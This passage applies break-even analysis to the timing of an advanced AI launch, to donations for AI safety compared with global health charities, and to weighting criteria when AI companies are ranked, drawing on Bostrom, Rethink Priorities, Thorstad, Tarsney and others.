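With 40 years of life expectancy, *m* is 2.5% a year. If research removes 5% of the risk each year, the break-even risk is 2.5 ÷ 7.5, or about 33%. Bostrom's exact formula gives 32%. Launching now gives people longer lives on average than waiting only if the risk is below that level. Compared with never launching, launching now is still far better at that level and remains better until the risk reaches 97%.

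Suppose launching advanced AI today carries a 50% risk of extinction. On Bostrom's assumptions, life expectancy is 40 years if AI is never launched, 700 years if it is launched now, and 774 years if it is launched after a wait of almost nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32%. Someone who launched now because 50% is below the 97% break-even point would give up 74 years of life expectancy.

The next table applies his formula to other cases, without discounting.

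| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch now if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Someone who puts the extinction risk at 50% should launch at once if safety research is very slow, because waiting would achieve too little. If research is very fast, the wait should be short, because the work will soon be finished. The wait should be longest when research moves at a moderate pace. People who agree on the extinction risk may therefore disagree about when to launch because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds.

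### What moves the best date

Bostrom then adds features that his first model leaves out. Their effects are easiest to follow when the risk is 50% today and research removes 5% of it each year. Without those features, the best wait in that case is almost nine years.

Discounting future years by 3% lengthens it to about 15 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less, while the years people could lose in a failed launch come soon and keep most of their weight.

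If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to about six years. Further improvements in quality of life shorten the wait by less and less. With the same discounting and pace of research, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 52%, because waiting would still improve people's chances of living to enjoy it. Heavier discounting lengthens the best wait if life after the launch is no better than life now, but shortens it if life after the launch is much better.

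The models so far treat a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that extra years become less valuable as they accumulate. Bostrom takes a moderate figure for this effect from research on health choices, and including it brings the wait in this case back up to about nine years.

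He also doubts that safety research will progress steadily. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, good progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A month of waiting therefore adds the most safety just after the system is ready. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios the best pause comes at that point and lasts a few months or years, and in some, people should even hurry through the earlier stage to reach it.

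This advice works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom says the leading company is ahead by a few months at most, and a company with a three-month lead can't pause for two years without being overtaken. People who doubt that anyone will stop at that point therefore have a reason to prefer slower progress now, although in his model a month of delay is worth less now than it would be later.

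### Counting people who don't exist yet

All these figures count only people who are already alive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had considered everyone who might ever live. By its lowest estimate, each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than advancing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure was over ten million years.

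The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper already said that people who care mainly about those now alive would have to balance speed against safety, and the 2026 paper works out that balance. Counting future people as well as those now alive lengthens the justified wait from nine years to millions of years.

The *m* ÷ (*m* + *s*) rule puts the contrast in more practical terms. For a person, *m* is the yearly chance of dying. For humanity as a whole, it is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, because humanity survives the deaths of individuals. If that chance is 0.1% and research removes 5% of the AI risk each year, the break-even risk for humanity is 0.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 2%, compared with about 33% for a person. Humanity should therefore wait until AI is much safer than an individual would require.

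*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a similar result by weighing the background danger of waiting against the danger of launching. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish developers would accept more risk, and that spreading safety techniques among them might not always reduce it. The formula shows one way this could happen. A developer who will launch once the risk falls to 32% has to wait nine years if it starts at 50%. A new technique that immediately cuts the risk to 40% shortens the wait to about four and a half years, but the developer still launches at 32%, so the public gets the technology earlier at the same risk.

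Some people who give great weight to the far future don't accept the priority Bostrom set in 2003. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects are comparable in expected value to reducing extinction risk.

### Would people accept the same odds as a certain loss?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability in his model can also stand for the share of the population that dies at the launch. One reader pointed out that if a 97% chance of killing everyone breaks even, so does a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader concluded that the gamble must be monstrous too.

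Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he built the later models because the first leaves so much out. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a chosen group differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. A plan that kills some people and spares others also produces great inequality, which troubles some people even when everyone had the same chance of survival beforehand.

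His first point is fair, but the objection doesn't depend on the 97%. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is still to launch at a 32% risk, which by the same reasoning is equivalent to killing 32% of people for certain. The moral distinction looks weaker when someone decides to launch a system knowing the odds than when technology simply advances. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats a risk of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people, and that those who think extinction is worse could arrive at lower break-even risks.

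Other critics objected to counting only existing people. They argued that living people care what happens after they die, so a calculation that ignores the end of humanity gets their interests wrong. Bostrom answered that he doesn't regard counting only existing people as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated view and that working out the parts separately is useful. He also observed that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who haven't been conceived. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any.

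Even a little concern for the future makes the wait much longer. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the 50% case, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%. They would still have a life expectancy of nearly 700 years. A long extra wait reduces existing people's life expectancy relatively little because life expectancy changes slowly near the best launch date, while the risk keeps falling.

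### Would the answer always be to wait?

The reader who objected to the 97% figure also raised the puzzle that repeating the calculation could delay the launch forever. If the calculation recommends a three-year delay, then a year later the people alive will again have about 40 years left on average, so a new calculation will recommend another three years.

In the simpler models, the planned launch date doesn't change as long as safety research progresses as expected. When the risk is 50% and research removes 5% of it a year, the best wait is 8.8 years. One year later the risk is 47.5% and the best wait is 7.8 years, so the launch date is the same. If the research has achieved nothing in that year, the risk is still 50% and the best wait is still 8.8 years, so the launch date moves back a year. It will keep moving back for as long as people expect progress that doesn't happen.

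The puzzle is stronger when each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In that version, the original plan is to wait about nine years. Someone who repeats the calculation on the planned date, ignoring the years people have lived in the meantime, would conclude that they should wait about two more. Each further repeat adds a shorter delay because the risk has fallen, so the delay isn't endless.

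Bostrom describes two other ways a pause might never end. People often give immediate downsides much more weight than later ones, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. And the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades left to live, so each new group has its own reasons to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about it happening under a single dominant developer or an international body.

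### Longer lives without superintelligence

Critics also objected to Bostrom's assumption of 40 years. Medicine might extend lives considerably without superintelligence, and they said he explored this possibility without estimating how likely it was.

Longer life expectancy without advanced AI would lower the break-even extinction risk, but how much depends on whether the alternative to launching now is never launching or launching later. Suppose ordinary medical progress raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100. If the alternative is never launching, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 93%, because 100 years is still far short of the 1,400 expected with advanced AI. If the alternative is launching later, with 5% safety progress a year, it would fall from 32% to 15%, because people who can expect to live until a safer launch have much less to lose by waiting.

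Bostrom accepts that slower aging could justify a longer wait before launching advanced AI. If people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, a launch in 50 years might make sense, because they would lose less by waiting that long than people now lose by waiting ten years. The treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, because a well-founded expectation of it would already raise people's life expectancy. In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. But he doubted that either would reach enough people soon, partly because medical trials and worldwide distribution take time. His tables include a case in which the death rate falls to its lowest level before the launch, but readers who use it have to supply its probability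 themselves.

### Who gains, who bears the risk and who agrees

People's remaining years vary widely around the average of 40. A person with 10 years left and one with 70 have similar now-or-never thresholds, 99% and 95%. But if research removes 5% of the risk each year, the first should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 66%, and the second only below about 21%. At a risk of 40%, the first should therefore want to launch now and the second should want to wait. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable ones. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date overall is also earlier. Jones finds a similar division by income, because poorer people gain more from higher consumption and should be willing to risk more for it.

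The calculation also assumes that everyone who survives gets the long life. If only a tenth of them do and the rest still have 40 years, the average is 176 years, which gives a now-or-never risk of 77%. The break-even risk for the other nine-tenths is zero, because they share the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom focuses mostly on how the launch date affects different groups, and sets aside questions such as which countries benefit most.

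The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, however good the odds, and a launch would affect everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He suspects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He doesn't report any survey that has asked this.

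Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström finds this too convenient, because policymakers may adopt the conclusion and ignore the disclaimer.

Even a worldwide vote on launching advanced AI immediately would need to state the alternative. For example, a voter might put the risk at 60%, want only to live as long as possible, and accept Bostrom's figures. If safety research removes 5% of the risk each year, that voter should support an immediate launch when the alternative is never to launch, but oppose it when the alternative is to launch in ten years.

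## Comparing AI safety with other uses of money and effort

How long people should wait for safer AI depends on how fast safety research progresses, and that research takes money and skilled people that could do good elsewhere. Many things are worth their cost, so a donor also needs to know how AI safety work compares with other uses of the money. The useful break-even value is the effect at which a dollar spent on AI safety does as much good as a dollar spent on the best alternative.

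### Matching a malaria charity

AI safety is usually compared with global health, because trials and surveys show fairly well what money spent on global health buys. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives average costs per life saved that range from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 a life. Some of that money had other aims, so the expected cost per life was somewhat lower for the programmes meant to save lives.

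At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so AI safety spending does equally well if

fall in the chance of extinction × 8.2 billion = 200,000,

which gives a fall of about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000. This counts only people now alive.

As with the earlier safety rule, a donor's p(doom) affects only the share of the danger that the money must remove.

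| Chance of extinction without the spending | Share that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.024% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has to believe that $1 billion would remove a quarter of it, which is a lot to expect from any research programme. If they put the risk at 1%, they only have to believe that the money would remove 1/400 of it.

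The cost of saving a life through charity also rises as more money is spent, because a charity funds its best opportunities first. Extra money therefore buys less than the average suggests. GiveWell (2021) gives a hypothetical example in which the first $1 million of malaria nets saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million, spent where malaria is rarer, saves them at $8,000 each. Another $1 billion would more than triple the amount GiveWell directed last year. If the extra lives cost $8,000 each, spending that $1 billion on AI safety would have to reduce the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points to break even.

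Global health funding is now growing at about that pace. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of both global health and AI safety, has promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that more money lowers the value of the last dollar, but expects good opportunities to remain after the money is spent. Coefficient Giving had already halved its standard for global health grants. Under its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a grant now has to save a year of healthy life for $100, up from $50.

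That standard allows the comparison to be made in years instead of lives. At $100 per healthy year, $1 billion buys 10 million healthy years. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, extinction would take away about 330 billion years of life, so the break-even fall in extinction risk is 0.003 percentage points. This is half the 0.006 points required under the old standard, though there is no new evidence about AI safety work.

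GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. The estimates for AI safety are much rougher, because researchers can count deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but nobody can observe a fall of 0.0024 percentage points in the chance of extinction.

### When safety work might backfire

Safety work could also make things worse. Research that makes AI more reliable may speed up its adoption, and warnings about how powerful it could become may attract people who want that power. Suppose a project has probability *q* of lowering the risk by an amount *a*, and otherwise raises it by *b*. It breaks even when *q* equals *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which is the harm divided by the harm plus the benefit, as with the doctor's treatment threshold.

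If the possible harm is as large as the possible help, the project needs a better than even chance of helping. If the harm would be half as large as the help, that chance must be more than one third. If the harm would be three times as large, the chance must be more than three quarters.

A project that passes that test is better than nothing, but a donor who could buy malaria nets instead needs it to do at least as much good as the nets would. If the project has a 70% chance of helping by *a* and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, its expected effect is 0.7*a* − 0.3*a*, or 0.4*a*. To match the charity, *a* must be 0.0024 ÷ 0.4, or 0.006 points.

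| Chance of equal harm | Effect needed per $1 billion if the work helps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0024 points |
| 10% | 0.003 points |
| 30% | 0.006 points |
| 40% | 0.012 points |
| 49% | 0.12 points |
| 50% or more | no effect is large enough |

If a project could raise the risk by as much as it could lower it, a small chance of backfiring reduces its expected benefit only slightly, but a chance near 50% removes almost all of it. A donor may therefore do better with a modest project that almost certainly helps than with an ambitious one that might not. For example, a project with a 95% chance of lowering the risk by 0.004 points and a 5% chance of raising it by the same amount lowers it by 0.0036 points on average. A project with twice the effect in either direction but a 35% chance of backfiring lowers it by only 0.0024 points on average.

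### Rethink Priorities' model

The research organisation Rethink Priorities included the possibility of backfire in a 2023 model that compares global health, animal welfare and work on existential risks. Users enter a range for each uncertain input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations and calculates a result for each. In the model, a project changes the risk of extinction for a few decades at most. By default, the model counts the benefits over 1,000 years, with a population no larger than the Earth can support.

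The default settings for a very large project on AI misalignment are cautious, and include a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the help would have been. By the formula above, a project with harm that small breaks even at a 23% chance of helping, well below the default of 70%.

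The 97.3% matters more. On average, such a project has only about 1.6% of the effect it would have if it worked. If we count only people now alive, matching malaria nets would require each $1 billion to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points in the cases where the project works, which is sixty times the original figure.

When Rethink Priorities ran the model far into the future, work on existential risk had a much higher expected value than the other causes. But with 150,000 draws, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilized only after billions of draws. This happens because nearly all the value comes from very rare cases. If a project changes whether humanity survives in one draw out of a million, a batch of 150,000 contains no such case about 86% of the time.

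The software also draws each input independently of the others, which could determine the result. Rethink Priorities warns that the expected value could become hugely negative if projects are more likely to backfire in futures in which humanity would have spread quickly through space.

The most promising animal welfare projects scored much higher than the leading global health ones, so malaria nets may be the wrong comparison for AI safety. If a donor thinks an animal charity is ten times as good as the nets, AI safety work has to reduce the risk by ten times as much to break even, or 0.024 percentage points.

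Risk aversion can make the expected value of AI safety work negative when it would otherwise be positive. One standard method, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, gives less weight to unlikely gains and more to unlikely losses. In a common version, the analyst squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The default project has a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of harming. After squaring, the chance of helping counts as 0.036% and the chance of harm as 1.6%, so the project scores below zero even though the harm would be less than a third as large as the help. Milder risk aversion can also make the score negative. An exponent of 1 means no risk aversion, and the score turns negative at about 1.4. Most of the model's own risk-averse scores for such a project are negative too.

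Someone who most wants to avoid the worst states of the world, and doesn't mind the chance of having wasted money, should instead give *more* weight to preventing extinction. Laura Duffy compared several attitudes to risk in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* and got complicated results. According to the review *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, one of her clearest findings was that campaigns to free hens from cages are good value under nearly every reasonable kind and degree of risk aversion.

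Some philosophers have argued that people should be cautious when choosing for others whose attitude to risk they don't know. This principle would make preventing extinction less important, because the future could go badly if humanity survives. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that no known way of combining different people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable answers when a choice affects how many people will exist.

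Rethink Priorities (2026) has since launched a fund for donors, with a newer model that divides an assumed $200 million among several charitable funds, $2 million at a time. Each fund's score falls as it receives money, so changing one input tends to shift part of the budget, whereas in the older comparison it might have changed which option ranked first. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns, however, that small changes in the shares of total extinction risk attributed to AI, biology and nuclear weapons can move large parts of the allocation.

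The newer model also accounts for how AI could reduce the value of the alternatives. If AI kills everyone in ten years, a child saved by a malaria net today still loses most of the life they would have had. At launch, a worldview with a 20% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe cut the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI by 20%. In the malaria comparison, that lowers the break-even fall only from 0.0024 to 0.002 points, so even a high p(doom) does little to weaken the case for malaria nets.

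One commenter worried about bias, because the model requires many subjective decisions and members of the research team had mostly worked on animals and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, disputed this account of who had done the work and asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong. A critic could also calculate how much a suspect input would have to change to alter the allocation noticeably.

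### When future people count

All the break-even falls so far leave out people who haven't been born. Suppose that about 10 billion people live in each century, and that after this century humanity faces a constant chance *r* of extinction in every later one. Counting this century, humanity would then last 1 ÷ *r* centuries on average if it survives the present danger. Extinction now would cost 10 billion ÷ *r* lives, and the fall that matches 200,000 lives is

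200,000 × *r* ÷ 10 billion.

| Later extinction risk per century | Expected lives at stake | Break-even fall for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 0.0004 points |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 0.00002 points |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion | 0.0000002 points |

The philosopher David Thorstad's argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) concerns the first row. People who think AI is very dangerous often think humanity faces high risks in general. But if the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only five more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely gains 20% of five, or one century. If the risk is 2% in every century, humanity can expect fifty more, and removing this century's risk gains 2% of fifty, which is also one century. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point gains less on the pessimist's assumption (a twentieth of a century) than on the optimist's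 (half a century).

The break-even quantity in Thorstad's model is the later risk. If $1 billion lowers the present danger by 0.0001 points, the spending does as much good as buying malaria nets when the later risk is 5% a century, and more good when the later risk is lower.

The standard reply is that this is an unusually dangerous time, and that the risk will later fall and stay low, perhaps because a safe superintelligence protects humanity. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect a fall that is large, soon and lasting. A delay of a few centuries would still leave much of the value of surviving this one, but a much longer delay would not. If the 20% risk per century lasts for five centuries, people who survive this one have a 41% chance of reaching safety, which reduces the value of surviving it by about three fifths. If the risk lasts for twenty centuries, their chance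 is 1.4%, and almost none of that value remains.

Another reply is that future centuries may be more valuable than this one. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, and the risk is a constant 20% per century, then removing this century's risk is worth five of today's centuries. Without growth, it would be worth only one. Thorstad considers such cases and finds that growth raises the value of removing the risk, but not to astronomical levels while the risk remains high. His argument also doesn't affect the malaria comparison, in which the future had no weight.

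Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, asked in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) how long the effects of today's work would last. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Tarsney worried that a later event might cancel the effects of today's work. Humanity might survive this century and die out in another, or it might die out now and another intelligent species might replace it. In either case, preventing extinction today would stop making a difference. He compared spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on helping people now, and solved for the yearly rate of such events at which the two are equally valuable.

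The break-even rate is about one in a hundred million a year if civilisation stays on Earth at a constant size, and a little over one in ten thousand a year if it spreads through space. The rates differ so much because the expected value of survival is proportional to 1 ÷ *r* in the first case and roughly to 1 ÷ *r*⁴ in the second, where *r* is now the yearly rate of disruptive events. Settlers who travel outwards in all directions at a steady speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, so the latest years count most. Clatterbuck (2024) likewise ranked the persistence of effects and future growth above all other determinants of expected value in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on Rethink Priorities' work.

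Tarsney deliberately assumed that $1 million achieves very little, lowering the risk by about two chances in a hundred trillion. In the Earth-bound case, the break-even rate of disruptive events rises in proportion to this figure. Someone who thinks the money achieves a thousand times as much can therefore still prefer long-term work if disruptive events are a thousand times as frequent, about one in a hundred thousand years.

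Uncertainty about the rate of disruptive events also favours long-term work. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that these events happen once a century, and allows a 0.1% chance that they happen once in 100,000 years. In the space-settlement case, that small chance is enough to give long-term work the higher expected value, because the value at stake is enormous even when divided by a thousand. Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value, but that on some views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of vast benefits, which many people are unwilling to act on.

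A break-even analysis can also solve for the value of the future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for research funding, which improves health but may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. At the extinction risk estimated by superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), faster science does more harm than good only if the long-run future is worth over 22,000 years of wellbeing for everyone now alive. At the much higher risk estimated by specialists, the threshold is 111 years. Both figures assume that better science would also slightly lower the yearly extinction risk.

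### The same programme for a government and a donor

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without considering the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only the lives of a country's present citizens. They suggest that the United States could lower the chance of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for at most $400 billion, through measures against pandemics, nuclear war and risks from AI.

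At $10 million per statistical life and 340 million Americans, a $400 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.012 percentage points. It is therefore worth its cost if it achieves an eighth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect. Their estimate is a judgement, and a critic who thinks it is more than eight times too high can reject the programme without disputing their method. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner should give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the low end of expert estimates of the risk, but this assumes that doing so would remove the danger with certainty.

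AI safety spending has to meet a much higher standard for donors than for governments, because donors can save lives elsewhere for much less money. A US agency that pays $10 million to save a life will fund a $1 billion AI safety programme if it lowers Americans' risk of death by 0.00003 percentage points. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 needs a reduction of 0.0024 points, even after counting everyone in the world. Someone who expects the programme to reduce risk by 0.0005 points can therefore consistently urge Congress to fund it while giving their own money to malaria nets.

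Shulman and Thornley accept that a government following their advice would do less than a committed longtermist wants. They think most of the useful work would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway. They also think voters could accept a policy justified that way, but that few would agree to extreme sacrifices for people in the distant future.

### Choosing among AI safety projects

For a donor who has already decided to work on extinction risk, the alternative to a project is the next-best project of the same kind, rather than malaria nets. If projects only had to match the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets, this donor could pay up to $4.1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction, which is far too generous a standard for grants. Suppose the donors who care about extinction together hold $20 billion, and the risk is 10%. At $4.1 billion for each 0.01 points, they would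 run out of money after removing about 0.05 points. To remove the whole risk, they could pay only $20 million on average for each 0.01 points.

A project that costs $100 million for each 0.01 points is therefore about forty times as good as malaria nets, but it may still deserve no money if other projects can do the same for $20 million. This stricter standard depends on how much money is available. If new donors doubled the total to $40 billion, donors could afford to pay twice as much on average for each 0.01 points.

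People who choose a project also have to guess when it will be needed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Many people in the field favour work aimed at the earliest date, because the danger of an AI takeover is greater then and fewer people are preparing for it. The paper argues that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be afterwards.

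Each of them estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, given no takeover, by multiplying the probabilities of four things: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and those people not going wrong as they reflect and bargain. One author's estimates were 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other's were 0.044 and 0.068. To do the same good, work aimed at 2027 must therefore reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 on the first author's estimates, or 54% more on the second's. If a researcher could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, they would need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

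Those percentages make up only for a less valuable future. Forethought leaves aside how likely each date is, and a full comparison has to include it:

required ratio of risk reductions = (value in 2035 ÷ value in 2027) × (probability of 2035 ÷ probability of 2027).

If 2027 is half as likely as 2035, the work must achieve 2.6 to 3.1 times as much. If 2027 is a fifth as likely, the work must achieve 6.5 to 7.7 times as much. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should favour the work even if it achieves only four fifths as much.

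The authors think researchers and policy specialists who can start at once may well meet the 29% or 54% threshold, since very few people can do such work at short notice. They are less convinced about funders, who need time to find and build projects that can use large sums. The difference between the two groups has grown since they wrote in January 2026. A project that takes two years to produce anything can no longer help in the 2027 case, so no ratio would justify funding it for that case.

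They also compared 2035 with 2045, and found that work aimed at the later date would have to reduce the risk by 93% more on one author's figures and 58% more on the other's. The 93% seems to be a mistake, because the four probabilities listed for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note. Using 0.157 lowers it to about 75%. Neither author would put much weight on the difference, since they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable case.

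For work that tries to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, the comparison favours later dates, because such work is useful only if there is no takeover, and the authors think that is more likely when AI arrives later. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% for 2027 and 80% for 2045, and both dates were equally likely, an effort to prevent coups or improve public debate would have to achieve a third more in the 2027 case to be worth the same.

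## Break-even weights when evaluation scores are combined

Donors can compare very different projects using one quantity, such as the reduction in extinction risk per dollar, but people who compare AI companies or systems usually have to work with separate scores for things like transparency and resistance to misuse. Someone has to decide how much each score counts before anyone can say which company or system did best.

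### The weight at which two companies tie

To get a weighted score, an analyst multiplies an option's score on each criterion by the weight of that criterion and adds up the results. The weights sum to 100%. Suppose company A scores 80 for transparency and 50 for safeguards, while company B scores 60 and 65. If transparency gets a weight *w* and safeguards get the rest, A's total is 50 + 30*w* and B's is 65 − 5*w*. These are equal when

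50 + 30*w* = 65 − 5*w*, so that *w* = 15 ÷ 35, or about 43%.

A leads if transparency has more than 43% of the weight, and B leads if it has less. With equal weights, A leads 65 to 62.5.

The 15 is B's lead on safeguards, and the 35 is that lead plus A's 20-point lead on transparency. For any two options that each win on one criterion, the break-even weight on the first criterion is

second option's lead on its criterion ÷ the sum of the two leads.

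This calculation has the same form as the doctor's treatment threshold. An error in the scores changes the break-even weight. If B's safeguards deserve 70 rather than 65, B's lead is 20 points and the break-even weight rises to 50%.

If A were better on both criteria, no weights could put B ahead. A would then dominate B, which means that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance makes disagreement about the weights irrelevant to the comparison, but it becomes rarer as criteria are added. If the criteria were unrelated, one of two options would dominate the other half the time with two criteria, 3% of the time with six and 0.2% of the time with ten. AI systems that score well on one criterion tend to score well on others, so dominance is more common than that.

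*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares ways of testing language models using three measures of quality. For models with 2 billion parameters, the same question format, scoring metric and number of worked examples scored best on all three measures, so the weights on the measures did not affect those choices. No single way of combining results from several prompts was best on every measure. Averaging them tracked progress in training better, while taking the best result separated the models more clearly from guesswork.

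### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

Analysts often rescale scores before adding them, especially when the criteria are measured in different units. A common method gives the best option on each criterion 100 and the worst 0. Company A then scores 100 for transparency and 0 for safeguards, Company B scores 0 and 100, and they tie when each criterion has a weight of 50%. Any two companies that each lead on one criterion would break even at the same weight, whatever the size of their leads.

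The 43% and 50% weights describe the same trade-off. On the original scale, weights of 43% on transparency and 57% on safeguards make one point of transparency worth three quarters of a point of safeguards, so A's 20-point lead in transparency cancels B's 15-point lead in safeguards. On the new scale, both leads become 100 points, so they cancel at equal weights.

The claim that transparency is 45% of what matters is incomplete unless it specifies the scale of the scores. Someone who gives transparency that weight prefers A on the original scores and B on the rescaled ones, without having changed their mind about either company. It is better to ask people whether they would accept a fall in transparency from 80 to 60 in return for a rise in safeguards from 50 to 65. Their answer is a choice between A and B that doesn't depend on the scale the analyst uses.

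Rescaling also means that adding a company that can't come first can change the break-even weight between the others. Suppose company C joins the comparison with 20 for transparency and 60 for safeguards. B beats C on both, so C can never come first. But C now has the lowest transparency score, which raises B's rescaled transparency score from 0 to 67. The weight on transparency above which A leads B rises from 50% to 75%.

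*Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) retells an example that Belton and Gear published in 1983. Three options have scores on three equally weighted criteria, and the analyst divides each score by the total for its criterion. The second option leads the first by 0.47 to 0.45. Adding a fourth option, an exact copy of the second, puts the first ahead by 0.37 to 0.29. The copy raises the totals most on the criteria where the second option is strong, so the second option's high scores shrink most when the analyst divides by the new totals.

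### More than two criteria

With many criteria there is no single break-even weight, because raising one weight means lowering others and there are many ways to do that. One approach is to change a single weight, keep the others in the same proportions to each other, and find the point where the ranking reverses. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997) developed a method of this kind in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* and used it to find the most critical criterion in a decision.

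The next table applies the idea to the two leading options in a worked example from Triantaphyllou and colleagues. Option 2 scores higher, with 22 points to 21.5.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 20% | 15% | 40% | 25% |
| Option 1 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Weight at which they tie | 22.6% | 10.5% | 33.3% | none |

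Raising the weight on criterion 1 by 2.6 percentage points would reverse the order of the options, whereas the weight on criterion 3 would have to fall by almost 7, so the largest weight, on criterion 3, is not the most critical. There is no need to debate the weight on criterion 4 in this comparison, because the options have the same score on it.

An analyst can also vary all the weights at once to find the smallest change that puts a given option first, as *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods* (1995) proposes. Here, moving 2 percentage points from criterion 2 to criterion 1 is enough. Few people could defend a weight of 15% over one of 13%, so the two options are effectively tied.

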